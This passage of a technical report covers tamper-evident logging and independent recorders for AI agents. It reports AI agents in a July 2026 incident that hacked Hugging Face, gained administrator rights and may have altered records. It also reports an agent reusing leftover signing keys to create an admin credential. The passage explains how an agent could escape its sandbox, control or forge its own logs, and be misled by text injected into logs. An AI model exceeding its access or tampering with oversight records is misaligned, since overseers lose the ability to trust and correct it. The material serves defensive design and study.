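where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and then replaces *K*. From time to time it also saves a copy of the running tag in the log. An intruder could cut the log back to one of these saved tags and reuse it, so Nitro encrypts each copy with a value that it derives from its secret state and then overwrites. If somebody alters the log, the auditor recomputes the saved tags and looks for the last one that matches. Everything up to there is intact. This avoids the main drawback of a single tag at little extra cost.

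eBPF restricts what programs can do in the kernel, so Zhao and colleagues had to fit the cryptography to it. They chose Chaskey, an algorithm for authentication codes that is about eight times as fast as the usual alternative when a program cannot use the processor's special encryption instructions. They shortened the records, which averaged 24 bytes in a test that simulated a mail server, against 850 for Linux's standard audit program. Each processor core has its own key and tag, so cores don't wait for one another. The secrets for all 36 cores of the test machine took up less than 2 kilobytes, while an earlier system, KennyLoggings, kept 3.2 megabytes of keys in memory.

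The researchers compared Nitro with QuickLog2, the fastest earlier tamper-evident system, and with eAudit, a fast recorder without tags. They also built a version of eAudit that uses Nitro's tags. Each test ran 30 times. Under heavy load, the systems lost these shares of their log data:

| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit with tags | eAudit without tags | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
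| Listing files | 98.0% | 48.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Repeated reads and writes | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven workloads, QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 per cent of its data, and Nitro lost at most 2.2 per cent. QuickLog2 relies on Linux's standard audit program, which discards records when it falls behind. A log with 98 per cent of its data missing can still pass its integrity check, because the tags cover only the records that were kept. The second column shows that adding good cryptography to a fast recorder isn't enough either, as eAudit lost far more data with the tags than without them.

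Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier secure systems under heavy load, and 2 to 10 times lower with ordinary programs such as a web browser. Most of the speed gain came from separate keys for each core, and most of the reduction in lost records came from better-timed buffering. Nitro uses about 345 megabytes of ordinary memory, and up to 65 more in the kernel.

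Researchers also tested Nitro by replaying two known attacks 20 times each and altering the logs. Nitro detected the changes every time and identified the intact records. The researchers had saved a tag after every record. Normal use saves fewer tags, so an auditor would be less sure where the intact part ends.

A variant, Nitro-R, drops repeated events before tagging them, treating two identical system calls by the same process within a second as one. This removed 88 per cent of records under heavy load and half with ordinary programs. Nitro-R is a poor choice for an agent that handles money, because the repetition may be what an investigator is looking for. The researchers recommend plain Nitro for financial systems.

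### Preventing changes with hardware

Nitro can reveal that somebody has wiped the log but cannot restore it. Other systems use hardware to prevent changes to the log. HardLog and OmniLog send events to a separate circuit board with storage that the main computer cannot rewrite. HardLog makes the computer wait while it stores a chosen set of critical system calls, and OmniLog covers more of them. NoDrop uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the log, and is designed to lose no records.

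Protecting stored records can slow a system down and require special equipment. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on an Intel machine, Nitro's overhead was on average less than a tenth of NoDrop's. A company that rents its servers from a cloud provider usually cannot attach a circuit board to them. Crosby and Wallach also object that "write only" appliances are secure only if they work correctly, whereas a log server with a Merkle tree has to prove its behaviour.

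The two approaches work well together. The recorder can tag each event immediately and, a second or two later, send it to storage that nobody can rewrite. An intruder can then destroy at most the last few seconds of records, and the tags show whether any of those records changed before reaching storage. Retention-locked cloud storage can replace the circuit board, so the company needs no special hardware.

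### Agent Flight Recorder

Nitro logs system calls, so it would have no field for the amount of a payment. *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026) describes a recorder that applies similar cryptography to tool calls. Each record has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of its code, and who delegated the task. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it. Without that reasoning, METR would have lacked its main evidence of why the agents acted as they did in the July 2026 incident.

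The recorder links its records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then combines each tree's root *M*ₜ with the result for the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

The recorder publishes only the 32-byte value *R*ₜ and a pointer to the previous value on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly. Because each value points to the one before it, a missing batch breaks the sequence. The company keeps the records and can encrypt each one under a separate key, which lets it disclose three records to an auditor without exposing the rest.

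The researchers tested a Python prototype of about 1,500 lines, mostly on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls. A typical record took 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. The added time is therefore about 27 microseconds, not the 48 the paper reports, though either is negligible compared with the time a call to a bank takes. Signing the message to the blockchain took roughly 30 milliseconds per batch, and a production system could do this in the background. Each record took up 512 bytes instead of 272.

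At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing 100,000 records on a secondary network that settles its accounts on the Ethereum blockchain costs $2.30 in batches of 100 and $22.95 in batches of 10. On Ethereum itself, the batches of 100 would cost $6,885. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer recent records unprotected. At one call a second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill, and an intruder who arrives just before it fills could alter the whole batch.

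To test detection, the researchers made changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records, including the last two:

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

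The hash chain missed only changes to the last record, which has no successor to link to it.

These percentages overstate the protection in the middle columns. The test must have left the later links unchanged for the chain to catch 90 per cent of edits, because an intruder could recompute those links without a key in this design. An intruder could also recompute a Merkle root stored next to the log. The published roots provide the protection against an intruder who controls the whole machine. The last record also did well because the 10,000 records divided evenly into batches of 100, which put it in a finished batch. If the log had stopped at record 9,950, the last 50 records would have had no published root. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that detecting a shortened log after a takeover requires copies on another machine.

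In one test, the eight separate fields helped investigators more than the cryptography did. A text search for a particular policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned only the correct match.

According to the paper, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's own audits. It recommends a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. The invoice agent probably doesn't need a blockchain.

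### A Merkle log inside the agent's program

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that adds policy checks and logging to agents. Its tutorial *Audit Logging & Compliance* says agents' actions must go into a "tamper-proof log" and provides a Merkle tree for this purpose. Whether the log is independent depends on where it runs.

In the tutorial's examples, the log is a Python object inside the program that uses it, and by default it exists only in that program's memory. If the program is the agent's harness, the log disappears when the harness stops. Python also does not prevent other code in the same process from reaching the object and replacing its tree with a new one. The function that checks the log's integrity belongs to the same object, so the check would pass on the new tree.

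An optional component saves the records to a file, links them in a hash chain, and adds an authentication code to each. In the example, the program that writes the log also supplies the secret key. This protects the file from programs that can write to it but don't have the key, but not from an agent that can read the key in the harness's memory or settings. The tutorial doesn't mention replacing the key after each entry.

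The toolkit also includes a compliance check, which lists the audit chain as addressing the risk "Insufficient Logging". The tutorial does not describe any check on which process holds the chain, so a company could score 10 out of 10 while the agent keeps its own record.

The company can fix this and keep using the toolkit. Microsoft lets programmers write their own code for storing records, and that code could send each record to the sidecar over its socket. The sidecar would then build the tree and hold the key. The tutorial also suggests publishing the tree's root for outside auditors. The recorder should do this automatically, to a place where the agent cannot write. Until the company makes at least one of these changes, the tree mainly detects accidental damage.

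### What cryptography adds to a separate recorder

When the agent has no access to the recorder or its storage, it ordinarily cannot rewrite the log, and cryptography is a second defence. Cryptography is useful when that separation fails, when someone other than the agent has access to the log, or when the investigator receives a copy.

In the July 2026 incident, METR could not rule out that agents with administrator rights had altered OpenAI's copy of the message board. If the board's server had sent a Merkle root to an outside witness each hour, METR could have compared the copy with the roots from before the agents gained those rights. A match would have shown that the messages covered by those roots were unaltered, but not whether the agents had altered or suppressed later messages.

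Roots stored elsewhere also protect against tampering by the people who run the log store. Retention locks stop them from deleting records early, but a misconfigured lock may go unnoticed for months, and a lock can't show an auditor whether an exported file has been changed. The auditor can check the file against a root from another source without access to the store.

In a sensible design for the invoice agent, the recorder links its records in a hash chain, includes the latest chain value in every heartbeat, and ends each run with a closing record. The log store builds a Merkle tree and sends its root every hour to the company's external auditor, who keeps it. Forward-secure keys are worth adding if the recorder sends records in batches, because batching leaves them exposed for longer. The hashing takes microseconds per record, and the auditor would store less than 300 kilobytes of roots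 a year.

Somebody also has to run the checks. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often run only some of them and assume they have verified the log. For example, they may confirm that a record is included but never compare the new root with an old one. The auditor should therefore schedule the consistency check, and treat a root that fails to arrive as seriously as one that doesn't match. Someone still has to read the entries even if the log passes every check, because a valid proof for record 412 means only that the recorder wrote 7746, and the investigator has to find out why.

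## What still has to be trusted

Proof that record 412 is unaltered is useful only if the recorder was working properly when it wrote 7746. Security engineers call a component trusted if a guarantee fails when the component misbehaves, whether or not it deserves trust. Better designs have fewer trusted components, but every design has some.

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent keep its shell and builds the strongest design so far: a sandboxed pod with a sidecar for the agent's notes, a payment recorder that holds the bank key on a separate node, retention-locked storage, and hourly Merkle roots for an outside auditor.

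### The kernel, the container runtime and the node

The agent stays inside its container only if the kernel and the container runtime work correctly. Docker and Kubernetes normally start containers with a program called runc. In late 2025, its maintainers disclosed three serious flaws, each of which could let a program break out of its container completely, according to their advisory on Openwall (2025). CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that an attacker could exploit them by starting a container with custom mount settings. The invoice agent cannot create pods, and it shouldn't be able to build images on the node. runc 1.2.8 fixed all three flaws.

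A sandbox adds a barrier, but it can have flaws too. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of agents escaping from virtual machines as well as containers, and of weaknesses in gVisor's networking code. The company therefore has to install security updates promptly and still plan for an escape.

An agent that escapes could take over its node. Istio assumes that whoever controls a node controls every program on it, including sidecars and gateways, but that the damage is limited to that node. The invoice agent could then falsify its later notes, because the sidecar is on the same node, but it could not tamper with the payment recorder on another node. Kubernetes can keep the agent and the recorder on separate nodes through taints, which reserve a node for chosen pods, and anti-affinity rules, which stop two pods from sharing a node.

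A powerful credential on the node would let the damage spread. Kubernetes guidance is to limit the number of nodes that run pods with powerful permissions. Log collectors usually run on every node, so if the collector's token could read secrets across the cluster, an escape on any node would expose all those secrets. The token should therefore allow only what the collector needs.

### The control plane and anyone who can edit pods

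Istio's analysis gives no such limit for the Kubernetes API server. Whoever controls it can run commands in any pod and remove security policies, and Istio can do little to contain the damage. Compromising istiod, the program that directs Istio's proxies and issues their certificates, generally has the same result.

For the invoice agent, this would let an attacker replace both recorders, take the bank key and send false heartbeats. Earlier records would survive because Amazon, not the cluster, enforces the retention lock. The company should therefore keep the log store outside the cluster, in an account that the cluster's administrators do not control.

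Some permissions that look minor give away much of the same power. The first three rows below come from Kubernetes' documentation and the last from Istio's:

| Permission | What it also allows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Request tokens for service accounts | Acting as those accounts, possibly including the recorder's | Grant it to nobody who runs agents |
| Read a node's proxy interface | Running commands in every pod on the node, with no entry in the Kubernetes audit log | Treat it as an administrator's permission |
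| Create persistent volumes | Reaching the node's own files | Let administrators create volumes and other users only request them |
| Create Istio traffic rules | Redirecting or dropping other programs' traffic | Have the recorder verify the log store's identity and refuse payments without a receipt |

The company should regularly check this assumption by listing every account with these permissions. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a new account with the same name as a deleted one inherits any rights that administrators forgot to remove.

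### Flaws in the recorder's own code

Even on its own node, the payment recorder has to interpret text that the agent wrote, and a flaw in the code that does this could give the agent control of the recorder. CERT Coordination Center's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (2025) describes flaws of this kind in a widely used log collector. Most involved tags, the labels that determine where Fluent Bit sends each record. Senders could influence some tags, and Fluent Bit did not check them properly, so a sender could make it misdirect records, accept forged ones or write files outside its log directory. Other flaws let senders skip a login under certain settings, or crash the collector with an overlong container name.

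Oligo, the security company that found the flaws, reports in *Critical vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit expose cloud environments to remote takeover* that one had been there for more than eight years. Fluent Bit (2025) lists four security flaws and one ordinary bug, and no reports of exploitation. Many of the flaws require network access to the collector. An outsider may not have that access, but an agent does if the collector is a sidecar that accepts records over the pod's network.

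Fluent Bit's developers fixed the flaws by cleaning up filenames, matching tags exactly and enforcing the login. The year before, they had fixed an unrelated flaw that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Fluent Bit* (2024) rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. More flaws of this kind are likely in any collector that accepts many formats.

A recorder for agents can avoid much of this risk by never letting the contents of a record determine where or how it is stored. The recorder should take the destination from its own settings and reject overlong values. Its code can also be short. The logging component of Airlock, a research design for containing agents, has 1,731 lines and is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors.

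### The recorder's image and updates

Updates fix flaws, but whoever controls them also controls the recorder. The manifest for the hardened pod names the recorder's image as `recorder:1.4`. Anyone with write access to the registry, the service that stores the images, could attach that name to a different image. The company can prevent this by specifying the image's hash in the manifest instead. If the build gives the same result every time, someone outside the agent's team can then build the image from source and compare the hashes.

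This precaution would have been relevant in the July 2026 incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents communicated through an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, a product that companies use to store software packages and container images. Agents later obtained administrator permissions on the cluster that ran it. If a company got its recorder from a registry on a cluster that agents could administer, it would have to check every copy.

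Even an update made in good faith can leave a flaw in place. The CERT Coordination Center named Fluent Bit 4.2.0 as the fixed version, while the Fluent Bit project also listed 4.1.1 and 4.0.13. According to an initial assessment in a December 2025 message on The Mail Archive, one flaw still partly affected 4.1.1. Whoever maintains the recorder should therefore confirm that their version includes the specific fixes.

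### Signing keys

Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a valid signature shows which key signed a record, but not which software used the key. An agent that obtained the recorder's signing key could produce false records that pass every check.

Agents can find forgotten keys. In one OpenAI test run, a model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company should give each recorder its own key, replace keys regularly and delete old ones everywhere. It can also keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request without releasing the key. An agent that took over the recorder could still request signatures, but it could not copy the key and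 keep signing after the company removed the agent from the recorder.

Airlock protects keys for outside services by giving the agent fake ones. A program outside the agent's virtual machine replaces them with the real keys, but only in approved requests.

### The clock

The recorder takes the time from its node's clock. If the payment recorder's node is seven minutes slow, it will record the 10:42 payment as happening at 10:35. If the fraudulent email arrived at 10:38, an investigator might then conclude that the email came too late to have caused the payment. Whoever controls the node, or the server that sets its clock, could cause the same error on purpose.

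Sequence numbers and hash chains keep one recorder's entries in order even if its clock is wrong. To compare records from different machines, the company needs a second source of time. The log store can record when each entry arrives, and a growing gap between that time and the recorder's timestamp would reveal a faulty clock. For payments, the company can also check the bank's timestamps.

The company can also prove that a record is recent without trusting the recorder's clock. Sokolov describes three methods from an internet standard for remote attestation: timestamps from synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers. If the auditor sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number, at 10:40 and a signed record contains it, somebody signed that record after 10:40. If the log store confirms receipt at 10:43, the signature must have been made between those two times. An epoch identifier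 works similarly, except that a trusted server sends the same value to many machines at regular intervals.

### The storage account

The company's entire history of records depends on the storage provider. If Amazon's retention lock failed, somebody could delete years of evidence. Closing the Amazon account also deletes the records, even locked ones. If the company encrypts the records, losing the encryption key makes them unreadable.

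Airlock sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. Abdollahi and colleagues state that they trust this service and its signed receipts, and that anyone checking the log must have a current and genuine view of it. Sending the records there therefore shifts trust to Microsoft.

The auditor's Merkle roots would reveal missing or altered records but could not restore them. To restore them, the company needs a second copy with another provider, under an account that different people control. *Agent Flight Recorder* shows how combining such precautions reduces dependence on any one of them. It protects records from before an attack as long as at least one of three conditions holds: the published roots remain available and unaltered, the outside checkers' keys and systems remain secure, or a copy of the log exists on another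 machine.

### People and models that read the log

A log also needs a reader who notices problems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned of its agents' attack a week after it happened. A company can test its readers by adding a harmless but suspicious event to the log and measuring how long someone takes to respond.

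If a language model reads the log, anyone whose text appears in it can try to influence the model. The invoice agent's log contains the agent's own notes and text from suppliers' emails. JSON encoding keeps this text in the right field, but the model still reads it and may treat it as an instruction.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. They added misleading text to records of attacks and asked the model to classify the records, summarize them or recommend a response. Without defences, the model labelled 68 per cent of the attacks harmless when the added text falsely claimed authority. Marking the records' fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15 per cent. Summarizing was the most vulnerable task, with forged formatting succeeding in 96 per cent of cases. The best defence overall combined marking the fields with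 restricting the model to fixed answers. It cut the average success rate across all tasks and types of text from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent, but false claims of authority still succeeded 33 per cent of the time in the classification task, more often than with marking alone.

A model that can also run commands is a bigger risk. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and asked eight models to investigate and fix the faults that the logs described. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried to run the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B, the worst of the eight, tried to run it in 86 per cent of trials. When Shah told the models only to report their findings, Llama still tried to run it in 30 per cent of trials, and the other seven did in less than 2 per cent.

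Microsoft's filter flagged only one of the 32 planted texts and Google's flagged none, although both detected the same texts without the surrounding log format. Recognizing an attack didn't always keep a model safe. Sonnet detected the planted text in 72 per cent of trials, yet in 19 per cent of all trials it tried to run a different dangerous command that it had come up with itself.

Newer models may resist better, but the company can choose safeguards that don't depend on that resistance. Shah recommends read-only tools, human approval for any change, and a separate check on proposed commands. Pandey and Bhujang add that a model should cite the fields that support a verdict of "harmless". For the invoice agent, an ordinary program should compare each payee's account number with the ledger. It would flag 7746 regardless of the surrounding text. A model could then help explain the mismatch,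 but only a person should be able to dismiss the alert.

### What remote attestation proves

An auditor outside the company cannot easily see which program is running as the recorder. Remote attestation provides evidence of this through a statement signed by the hardware. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines as a region that the processor isolates even from the operating system. Running programs in such regions is called confidential computing.

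An attestation of the payment recorder could work like this:

1. The auditor builds the approved recorder from its source code and computes its expected measurement *m*, a hash of the code and its starting settings.
2. The auditor sends the recorder a nonce, *n*.
3. The processor measures the recorder when it starts. On request, it signs a statement containing that measurement and *d* = H(*pk*, *n*), where *pk* is the public key for checking the recorder's signatures.
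4. The auditor checks that the processor's signature traces back to its manufacturer, that the measurement equals *m*, and that *d* is correct.

If the statement passes, the auditor can use *pk* to check the recorder's later records. The statement answers some questions about the recorder and leaves others open:

| Question | Does the statement answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the recorder start with the approved code? | Yes, if the hardware and its manufacturer's keys are sound |
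| Does the signing key belong to that recorder? | Yes, if the approved code creates the key and never releases it |
| Is the approved code free of flaws? | No |
| Has anyone taken over the recorder since it started? | No |
| Does every payment pass through it? | No, unless the measured settings also close every other route |
| Did the agent really check the ledger? | No |

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's replies had gone through a particular safety filter. In their tests, the check detected all 10 changes to the filter's code and all 100 altered replies. Protected replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer, and each attestation statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of about one cent, mainly because the protected region needed more memory. They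 stress that running the filter doesn't prove an answer is safe, since the filter makes mistakes and a flaw in the surrounding program might let the agent bypass it.

Sokolov tested a similar link between an agent's record and the state of its machine. The checks rejected a changed model measurement, a reused old statement and a forged record, but the security chip was simulated in software, so the test shows only that the method works in principle. Sokolov observes that attestation shifts trust to the hardware manufacturer and whoever checks the statements.

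Some researchers want to attest behaviour as well as code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it has permission to do. That would be more useful than attesting code alone, but the result would depend on how completely the system observes the agent.

### Confidential computing for the recorder

Airlock uses confidential computing so that the node's operating system does not have to be trusted. The agent and the recorder run in separate virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. All the agent's file and network requests go through the recorder's virtual machine. The recorder opens each new encrypted web connection only after the outside ledger has confirmed the record. An agent that took over its own virtual machine's kernel, or even the host, would still not control the log.

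If the agent also took over the recorder's virtual machine, the records already in the ledger would remain intact. The agent could alter records of the last few seconds of other activity, such as file accesses, and falsify any later records.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds with the two virtual machines, and to 95.0 seconds when the ledger was added. These figures are estimates because no commercial processor had the necessary Arm features, so the researchers emulated them. The design doesn't protect against physical attacks or a host that shuts the machines down. It also leaves some hidden channels, such as the timing of requests, through which the agent could signal to the host.

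Attestation and confidential computing seem worthwhile when the company doesn't control its machines or has to convince an outsider. For one invoice agent on the company's own cluster, reserving a node and installing updates promptly are probably better first steps.

### Agents that run their own infrastructure

Suppose the company has another agent maintain its software. That agent has no access to the recorder's pod, but it can approve changes to the code from which an automated system builds the recorder's image. It therefore controls the recorder, even though the permissions show the two as separate components.

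To find such routes, the company can list everything that the agent's credentials allow it to change, then everything that those things can change, and continue until the list stops growing. If the list includes the recorder, its keys or its storage, the recorder is not actually separate from the agent. The company has to repeat this check as the agent changes. Pirch and colleagues note that agents like OpenClaw can extend themselves by installing add-ons or modifying their own code.

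An agent that administers the cluster can change anything that runs there, so its recorder should run in a different cluster or cloud account, with credentials that only people hold. The agent can propose a change to the logging system, but a person has to approve and install it. Airlock offers a technical version of this restriction. Once the firmware has accepted the rules for how the two virtual machines communicate, neither the agent's machine nor the host can change them, and the attestation statement includes them.

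Attestation doesn't help if the agent wrote the approved code. If that code fails to record payments above £5,000, attestation will still correctly confirm that the approved recorder is running. The agent's own tests may also leave out those payments.

Banning AI from this work is probably unrealistic. Even Abdollahi and colleagues used Claude models to help debug code, though they checked the results themselves. A person should read every line of the recorder, which is feasible if it has a few thousand lines. Somebody other than the agent should write the tests. The logging team can also send known events through the old and new versions of the recorder and compare the records. If nobody outside the agent's control can do this, the company should treat the log as the agent's own account of what it did.

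### The assumptions in order

The order below applies to the invoice agent's strongest design. In the original hardened pod, the payment recorder shared a kernel with the agent, so the agent's node would rank near the top.

| What the company assumes | What fails if it is wrong | How to check or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The storage provider keeps locked records and the account stays open | The whole history, past and future | Outside Merkle roots; a second copy with another provider |
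| No agent controls the control plane, directly or through other systems | All later records from the cluster, and the bank key | List indirect permissions; keep the log store outside the cluster |
| The recorder's image contains the approved code | All later records from every recorder that uses it | Specify the image by hash; rebuild it independently; attestation |
| The recorder safely handles text from the agent | Later payment records, and the bank key | One simple format; short code; prompt updates |
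| The payment recorder's node is secure | Later payment records, and the bank key | Reserve the node; confidential computing |
| Only the recorder can use its signing key | The ability to tell genuine new records from false ones | A hardware security module; separate keys; regular replacement |
| Somebody reads the log and the agent's text does not mislead them | Timely detection, though the records remain | Test events; fixed rules; read-only models; human decisions |
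| The agent's kernel, runtime and sandbox contain it | The agent's later notes | Updates; a separate node for the payment recorder |
| The clocks are right | The order of events on different machines | Arrival times; nonces; the bank's records |

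## Independence from the company that runs the agent

Even if the agent cannot change the log, the company that runs the agent may be able to. Suppose the company also starts paying invoices for customers, and the £8,400 sent to the account ending in 7746 belonged to one of them. If the agent took the account number from a fraudulent email, the company may have to refund the money. If the log showed that the customer had supplied the number, the customer would probably bear the loss. The company therefore has a motive to change the field that records where the number came from, and its own staff administer the recorder, the cluster and the storage account.

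Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. A customer can hardly challenge a payment made by an agent if the company that runs the agent holds all the evidence.

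### Who relies on the log

| Who relies on the log | How it could mislead them | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The agent, or the staff who run it, could alter or suppress records | A recorder and a log store that other staff control |
| A customer | The company could also rewrite the log or supply a doctored extract | A way to check the log against something the company does not control |
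| An outside investigator or regulator | The company could also choose which systems and dates they see | The original content, the right to choose what to examine, and records from other organisations |

Limited access is enough for a customer, which needs only the records of its own payments and some proof that they are genuine. An investigator needs broader access because it doesn't know in advance which records will matter. In the July 2026 incident, METR could not show that the transcripts OpenAI supplied were complete. Hugging Face, the victim, may have had fewer records. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes the programmer Brian Kuan as saying that the company could retrieve only some of the attacker's logs.

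### Separation of duties

Nobody who directs an agent should be able to edit the record of what it did. Accounts departments separate duties in the same way. Usually one clerk approves the invoice, another releases the money, and a third compares the bank statement with the books, so a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice to both take money and hide the loss.

NIST's control catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, turns this rule into requirements that an auditor can check. Control AC-5 covers separation of duties in general, and AU-9 covers the protection of audit records, with numbered enhancements for systems that need more protection.

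| Control | What it requires | How the company could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Document which duties different people must hold, and set access rights to match | Nobody who runs the invoice agent can administer its log |
| AU-9 | Protect records and logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion, and alert named staff to any breach | Alerts go to the logging team, not to the agent's manager |
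| AU-9(2) | Regularly store records on a physically different system from the one they describe | The recorder sends records to a storage service outside the cluster |
| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage audit logging | Cluster administrators have no rights over the log store |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting chosen audit information | The logging team and the legal department must both agree |

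NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Only the high-impact baseline includes separate storage, and none of them includes two-person approval. A company can therefore follow the moderate-impact baseline without using either control.

Two-person approval would stop a single administrator from deleting the records of 17 November. It works less well if both people report to the manager who wants those records gone, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. One person could also get around the rule by instructing both the agent that requests a deletion and the agent that approves it. The company should therefore require approval from two people, each acting directly rather than through an agent.

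All these controls operate inside the company. They protect the log from a dishonest employee, but the directors can overrule everyone who operates them. A customer needs evidence from someone the directors cannot instruct, such as the external auditor who keeps the log store's Merkle roots.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but its logging articles do not require the logs to resist tampering. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside both annexes.

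*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

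Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, though activeMind.legal's *Article 19* shows that other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many medium-sized companies have a retention policy but no proof that it covers their AI systems.

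Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, as the European Commission's *Article 26* confirms for deployers. The Act therefore leaves the evidence with the organisations whose conduct an investigator may be examining. A provider that edited its logs would arguably break the duty to keep them, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require a design that would reveal the edit. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorized third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. This might cover an intruder who attacks the log, but probably not a provider that rewrites its own log.

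None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. It cites delays in technical standards as one reason. For products under Annex I, it also lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 where another product law gives equivalent protection.

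Older systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company first sells a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. How long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change.

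The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over some systems, including those whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. The AI Office can order a company to keep all the data it needs to assess compliance. It can also inspect premises, copy or seal records, appoint independent experts, and fine companies that give it false or incomplete information. These powers give investigators much of the access they need. But an order to preserve records cannot produce records that the company never made or has already deleted, and without outside evidence the AI Office might not notice that they are missing.

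### Guidance and draft standards

In February 2026, NIST asked the public how agents can "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny them (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Comments closed on 2 April. NIST planned to use the answers to shape a possible demonstration project, which would eventually result in a practice guide, but the paper gives no dates for either.

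The first question is worded as if the agent writes the log. A better question would be how another component can record the agent's actions, with the agent's stated intent in a separate field.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, along with traceable identity and human oversight. The report, which covers research priorities, followed an international meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. It creates no legal duties. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Independent logging fits this description well, since most of its techniques are decades old.

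Two individual drafts submitted to the IETF, neither a standard, are more specific. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes who should keep which records. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 19 November. The draft keeps the audit store separate from the agent because an agent's own records may be useful but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider.

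Kuehlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent at all and trust the audit store only partly. They would check the store's records against those of the services the agent used, and register the records of consequential actions in a public log. They would also record each change in what the agent is allowed to do, so that an auditor could tell whether an agent that paid £8,400 at 10:42 had permission then or only received it later. They say their draft does not solve cases in which all the participants collude or a service refuses to record what happened.

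*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for individual records. The draft dates from March 2026 and was due to expire on 29 September. Each record is a JSON object containing the agent's identity, the action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. Records can also be signed with the agent's own key. This signature can reveal changes made by whoever stores the log, but not a false entry made by the agent or by a company that holds the agent's key. A company that adopts the format should therefore have the recorder create and sign the records instead.

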